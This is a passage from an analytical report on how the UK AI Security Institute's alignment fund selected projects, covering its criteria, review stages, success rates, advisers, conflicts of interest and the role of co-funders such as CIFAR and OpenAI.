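The two answers are compatible if proposals had to meet a minimum on each criterion before reviewers compared their overall quality. They conflict if "holistically" meant that a strength could make up for failing a criterion. A brilliant idea from a team with no track record would be ruled out under the first reading but might stay in contention under the second. AISI gave no weights, scoring scale or pass marks in the call documents, so applicants could not tell which reading was right.

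AISI was also a little unclear about the criteria for full applications. In the first version of its guidance, it told applicants to address the five criteria in both EOIs and full applications. In the revised version, it mentioned only EOIs and said the second-stage panel would use "pre-defined selection criteria". These were probably the same five, because AISI never published another set.

AISI also said that funding decisions would take into account the amount requested, the project's length, the type of organisation and its technical needs. It listed these factors in a passage about designing a support package for each successful project, so they may have affected the support given more than the choice of projects.

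### Applying the criteria to a funded project

AISI did not explain in its announcement how any winner met the criteria. Its summary of one award is detailed enough to illustrate how the criteria might apply, but the reasoning below is not AISI's.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design and information design to AI. These branches of economics study how rules, incentives and access to information affect behaviour. AISI describes two strands of the project. One models how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time and the trade-offs this creates. The other, "memory design", starts from the fact that developers can build an AI system to remember or deliberately forget.

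The project is clearly relevant, since economic theory was one of the ten disciplines and the researchers address both alignment and control. There is also a good case that its work on memory design is innovative. An employer cannot make an employee forget a conversation, so economists who study people have had little reason to treat forgetting as something a designer can choose.

Actionability is harder to judge. The researchers aim to give policymakers and AI developers tools for governing AI behaviour, but a mathematical framework may need several further steps before a developer can use it. A reviewer might have asked for a worked example or a test on a real system. On capacity, both lead researchers hold named chairs in economics, which is strong evidence of expertise in the method. A reviewer would also have looked for someone on the team who knew how AI systems work. The public summary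 does not include a timeline or budget, so an outsider cannot assess feasibility.

A project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford shows feasibility more clearly. They are studying an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The team's alternative follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and steer. The method already exists, and the team plans to test it at a larger scale and see whether a change to the model's design speeds up training. The team will be able to tell whether these experiments succeed, although success would not by itself show that the method makes models safer.

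### From eligibility check to funding decision

AISI set out the following sequence in its answers to applicants:

1. The fund's team checked eligibility and carried out initial due diligence.
2. Research Sponsors reviewed the eligible EOIs against the five criteria.
3. Shortlisted applicants revised their proposals with a sponsor's help.
4. A formal assessment panel, independent of the sponsors, reviewed the full applications and made recommendations.
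5. A "Selection Board Panel" made the funding decisions.

After the awards, AISI wrote that "expert reviewers and a moderation board" had assessed the full proposals. The expert reviewers seem to be the assessment panel, but neither AISI nor the UK government said whether the moderation board was the selection board. They may have been separate, because moderation in grant-making often means checking that reviewers have scored consistently, which does not require the power to award money. AISI did not name any members of the panel or either board in the call documents or the announcement.

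AISI kept sponsors off the panel to avoid what it called "advocacy bias". A sponsor who has spent three or four weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to succeed and may overlook its faults. Sponsors were also not allowed to tell applicants the outcome.

This safeguard applied only to the second stage. About 700 applicants were eliminated in the first stage, when the sponsors reviewed the applications. Another 41 proposals were shortlisted but not funded. More than nine in ten unsuccessful applications therefore never reached the independent panel. This is consistent with Irving's statement in November 2025 that he and AISI's alignment team had reviewed the applications.

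AISI wrote the research agenda, made the shortlist and helped improve the shortlisted proposals. This made sense because few people can judge technical alignment research, and many of them work at or with AISI. But if AISI's reviewers underrated an approach, the panel could not correct them. The panel was independent only of the sponsors, and AISI did not rule out other members of its staff sitting on it.

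Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. They could not learn whether they had failed on one criterion or had narrowly lost to stronger proposals.

### How many succeeded

AISI received its 800-plus applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

| | Number | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | – | 100% |
| Shortlisted | 101 | At most 12.6% | At most 12.6% |
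| Funded | 60 | 59% | At most 7.5% |

The first stage was therefore much harder to pass than the second. AISI had told webinar participants that it had no quota and would shortlist EOIs according to their likelihood of winning funding. The 59% success rate at the second stage is consistent with that policy.

The 60 projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government. Applications came from 42, but AISI's announcement did not break them down by country, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers favoured some countries. Many of the other 34 may have sent only one or two proposals each.

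The number of grants depended on the money available as well as on merit. At an average of about £450,000 a grant, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so nearly half of the 60 winners may owe their grants to the money that arrived later. The "~100" applications that Irving described as very promising were probably the 101 on the shortlist, and some of the 41 that were not funded may have met every criterion.

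AISI planned to complete the first-stage review in a week with five working days. Reading 800 EOIs once, at 30 minutes each, would take 400 hours, or a full 40-hour week for ten people. Having a second person read each EOI would require 20 people. Reviewers could have started on early submissions in August, but AISI did not report when it began the review or whether it met the deadline.

### The staff and the advisers

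AISI's alignment team ran the fund, according to Resolution, a nonprofit that several of the team's members later joined. Benjamin Hilton, AISI's head of alignment, posted parts of the research agenda on the AI Alignment Forum, as Hilton's profile there shows.

Irving announced that he was leaving AISI in *Reflections on AISI*, an essay on his website. He wrote that he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would continue to advise AISI. He is now Resolution's chief scientist, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast.

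Five of the fund's seven outside advisers were professors: Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Shafi Goldwasser (Berkeley), Zico Kolter (Carnegie Mellon), Andrea Lincoln (Boston University) and Marcelo Mattar (New York University). The other two were Sydney Levine, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research.

On the fund's website, AISI wrote that the advisers would guide the fund's "direction and research focus". The UK government likewise described the project as "guided by" the board at launch, but by February 2026 it was calling the project "led by" the board. The later wording was probably imprecise, because AISI led the fund and its call documents gave the advisers no vote or scoring role. The advisers could still have influenced the results by shaping the priorities that reviewers used. AISI did not say how much of the agenda came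 from them.

### Conflicts of interest

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. AISI used the project as one of three examples in its announcement and named Bengio as LawZero's founder.

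Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and OpenAI is one of the funders. Such overlaps are common in a small field, and there is no evidence that either man took part in choosing projects.

AISI's published rule was that it would consider conflicts of interest from the EOI review onwards, "to ensure fair assessment". The rule did not define a conflict, specify who had to declare one, or explain whether a reviewer with a conflict had to leave the discussion. AISI mentioned no recusals when it announced the awards. Funders often keep such records private, so reviewers may have stepped aside without public notice, though an adviser who took no part in the assessment would not have needed to.

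### The funders' influence

AISI warned in its guidance that each member of the coalition could review and score applications by its own criteria. A funder could therefore decline to support a proposal that met AISI's five criteria. AISI did not publish the funders' criteria or say how many funders applied their own.

In July 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that its AI safety institute would contribute CA$1 million through CIFAR. A few days later, Davidson described the money as "specifically" for Canadian research, so eligibility for this part of the fund depended on an applicant's location.

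Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four projects received Canadian money. Each got $165,000 for one year, with a possible extension for a second. The first year costs $660,000 in total, which leaves $340,000 of CIFAR's $1 million. That would extend two projects at the same rate, so CIFAR would need more money to extend all four.

One of the four is innovative because it brings an established method into a new field. Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is studying failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a language model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing a failure. Jiang plans to estimate such risks with standard statistical tools for rare events, which people who evaluate language models seldom use.

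The other Canadian projects concern safety guarantees for groups of AI agents, further training to correct misbehaviour after a model's release, and using simulated physics data to study how models learn. It is unclear whether AISI included the four Canadian projects in its count of 60.

OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not affect the existing selection process and would increase the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund could support. This is plausible because AISI had identified the most promising applications by November 2025, almost three months before OpenAI announced the grant.

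OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects at an average of £450,000 each. OpenAI's statement implies that the proposals funded with this extra money were chosen through AISI's process, but AISI did not describe that step or say in its announcement which funder paid for which project.
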